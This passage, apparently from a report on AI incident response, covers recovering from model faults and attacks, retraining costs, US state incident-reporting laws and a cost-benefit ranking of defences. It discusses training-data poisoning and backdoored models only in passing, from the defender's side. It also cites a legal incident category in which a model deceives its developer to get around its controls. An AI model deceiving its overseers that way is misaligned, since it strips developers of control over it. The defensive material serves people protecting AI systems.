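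Developers discard gradients because they take up so much storage. At two bytes per number, the gradients for a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes per training step, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce 6.4 petabytes. It is more practical to record which documents were used in each step and save regular checkpoints. Investigators can then load a checkpoint, recompute the gradients for a few suspect documents, and see whether those documents push the model towards the bad behaviour. This can identify harmful text, but investigators would still have to find out whether anyone wrote it to cause that behaviour.

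### Recovering in order

The first steps of recovery are the same whether or not there was an attack, so engineers can start before they know the cause:

1. **Contain the damage.** Stop new releases, pause any training run that might be affected, and cancel any keys that an intruder might hold. Cloudflare stopped distributing bad files before it sent out a good one, since otherwise the next bad file could have undone the repair.
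2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy logs, checkpoints, settings and suspect data to storage that nobody under suspicion can edit. Restarting a machine erases its working memory, so where possible engineers should disconnect it and copy the memory first.
3. **Return to a known good version.** Use a version from before the earliest possible tampering, which may be well before the first complaint. Check its signature and test it, because a backup can also restore a stolen account or an old security hole.
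4. **Retrain if needed.** This is necessary only if the damage is in the weights and no sound version of them exists.
5. **Notify those affected.** Customers may need to change passwords or recheck work they did with the faulty model. This step finishes last, but someone should start on it immediately because legal deadlines may already be running.

Engineers don't always have to understand a fault before reversing the change that may have caused it. For the third of its 2025 bugs, Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 even though it was never able to reproduce the bug there. That was sensible because reversing it had little downside. But if an attack is possible, the investigation has to continue after the service recovers, since an intruder may have changed something else.

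Traffic should return in stages, as in a failover drill. Prince reports that most of Cloudflare's traffic was flowing again by 14:30, but that a backlog of login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

The cost of retraining depends mainly on when the damage began. Suppose a developer trains on 1,024 chips at $2 an hour each, as Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, and discovers on day 40 that someone damaged a checkpoint on day 30. Going back to day 30 wastes ten days of computing:

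1,024 × 24 × 10 × $2 = about $490,000

If the training data contained poisoned text from the first day, all 40 days of training may be lost, at a cost of about $2 million. The delay to the next release could easily cost more than that.

Some damage takes less work to repair. A developer can restore the previous version of a poisoned safety classifier within hours. If faulty web pages made a model worse at using one programming library, the developer might repair it with extra training on correct examples, then thoroughly test how it uses that library. But if a model has a dangerous backdoor, the developer should withdraw it and retrain from a point before the poison entered, because nobody can reliably remove a backdoor completely.

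### Legal duties to report

California already requires AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter per token, which for Olmo 3's larger model and full data mix gives

6 × 32 billion × 5.93 trillion = about 1.1 × 10²⁴

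This is about a hundredth of the threshold, so Olmo 3 wouldn't bring Ai2 under either law.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
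| First yearly summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

The California terms come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law sets the deadline at 15 days from discovery of the incident, although the California State Assembly's analysis describes it as 15 days from the incident itself. This matters for poisoning, which a developer may discover months later. New York's deadlines are in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

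Most of the attacks a developer faces would not have to be reported under either law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" as California's law:

- access to a model's weights, or changes to them, without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model
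- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely

Neither law would therefore normally require a report if someone poisoned a model so that it wrote bad code, took its service down for a week, or drove away customers with a false story. Contracts with customers and privacy laws may still require one.

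Where the laws do apply, uncertainty about the cause is a poor reason to delay reporting. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin before the developer is sure, and both states let the developer file a corrected report later.

The yearly summaries are unlikely to show how often AI services come under attack, because they cover only these rare incidents. European telecom companies have had to report major outages whatever the cause, so Naydenov and colleagues could calculate the share that were malicious. AI developers could produce a similar figure by pooling their incident records, including accidents.

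### Deciding what to protect first

A developer can compare defences by estimating how much each would save in an average year:

expected saving = yearly probability × days affected × loss per day × share averted

Dividing this by the yearly cost gives the saving per dollar. The numbers in the table are illustrative and describe an invented developer. For simplicity, we assume each problem happens at most once a year.

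| Problem and defence | Yearly probability | Days affected | Loss per day | Share averted | Yearly cost | Saving per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental quality loss: live tests and quick reversal of updates | 80% | 20 | $100,000 | 50% | $160,000 | $5.00 |
| Hostile traffic: flood protection and customer limits | 30% | 3 | $1,000,000 | 80% | $180,000 | $4.00 |
| Sabotaged training: two-person approval and narrow access | 4% | 30 | $500,000 | 60% | $120,000 | $3.00 |
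| False rumour: prepared replies and an outside auditor | 20% | 10 | $150,000 | 40% | $60,000 | $2.00 |
| Loss of a region: distant copies and failover drills | 1% | 90 | $1,000,000 | 30% | $150,000 | $1.80 |
| Poisoned data: pipeline audits and tests by subject | 2% | 60 | $400,000 | 30% | $120,000 | $1.20 |

For sabotaged training, for example, the expected saving is 0.04 × 30 × $500,000 × 0.6 = $360,000, which is three times the cost.

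Accidents come first in this table because they are so common, and a developer that considered only attacks would have missed the best use of its budget. The same tests and quick reversals would also limit some attacks, so their true value is a little higher.

The weakest number is the 2% chance of poisoned data. Developers have some experience of outages, but an attack that nobody noticed leaves no record to count. Changing this one number moves the defence from last place to first:

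| Yearly chance of damaging poison | Expected saving | Saving per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $14,400 | $0.12 |
| 2% | $144,000 | $1.20 |
| 10% | $720,000 | $6.00 |

The defence pays for itself if the chance is above about 1.7%, and it becomes the best purchase above about 8.3%. Nobody knows the chance well enough to say which case applies, so it makes sense to buy the cheapest part first, such as one audit of how much planted text gets through the filters, and use the result to decide whether to buy the rest.

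The table also assumes that attackers give up when a defence stops them. Flood protection and customer limits would stop attacks that had a 24% chance of succeeding each year (80% of 30%). Suppose that one in eight of the attackers behind them turns to stolen staff accounts instead. The yearly chance of sabotaged training then rises by three percentage points, from 4% to 7%, which adds

0.03 × 30 × $500,000 = $450,000

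to the expected loss. The protection against hostile traffic still prevents $720,000 of losses, but the net saving is only $270,000, or $1.50 per dollar. Two-person approval and narrow access now save $630,000, or $5.25 per dollar, and move from third place to first.

Buying both defences costs the developer $300,000 and saves it $900,000, even after some attackers switch methods. The developer should put the staff controls in place first, before flood protection leads any attackers to look for another way in.

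The one-in-eight figure is also a guess, and it will vary with the attacker. A gang that rents hijacked devices to flood websites may not know how to get into a training system, while a state can probably try both. Accidents don't shift from one route to another, so live tests and quick reversals are equally valuable whatever the attackers do.
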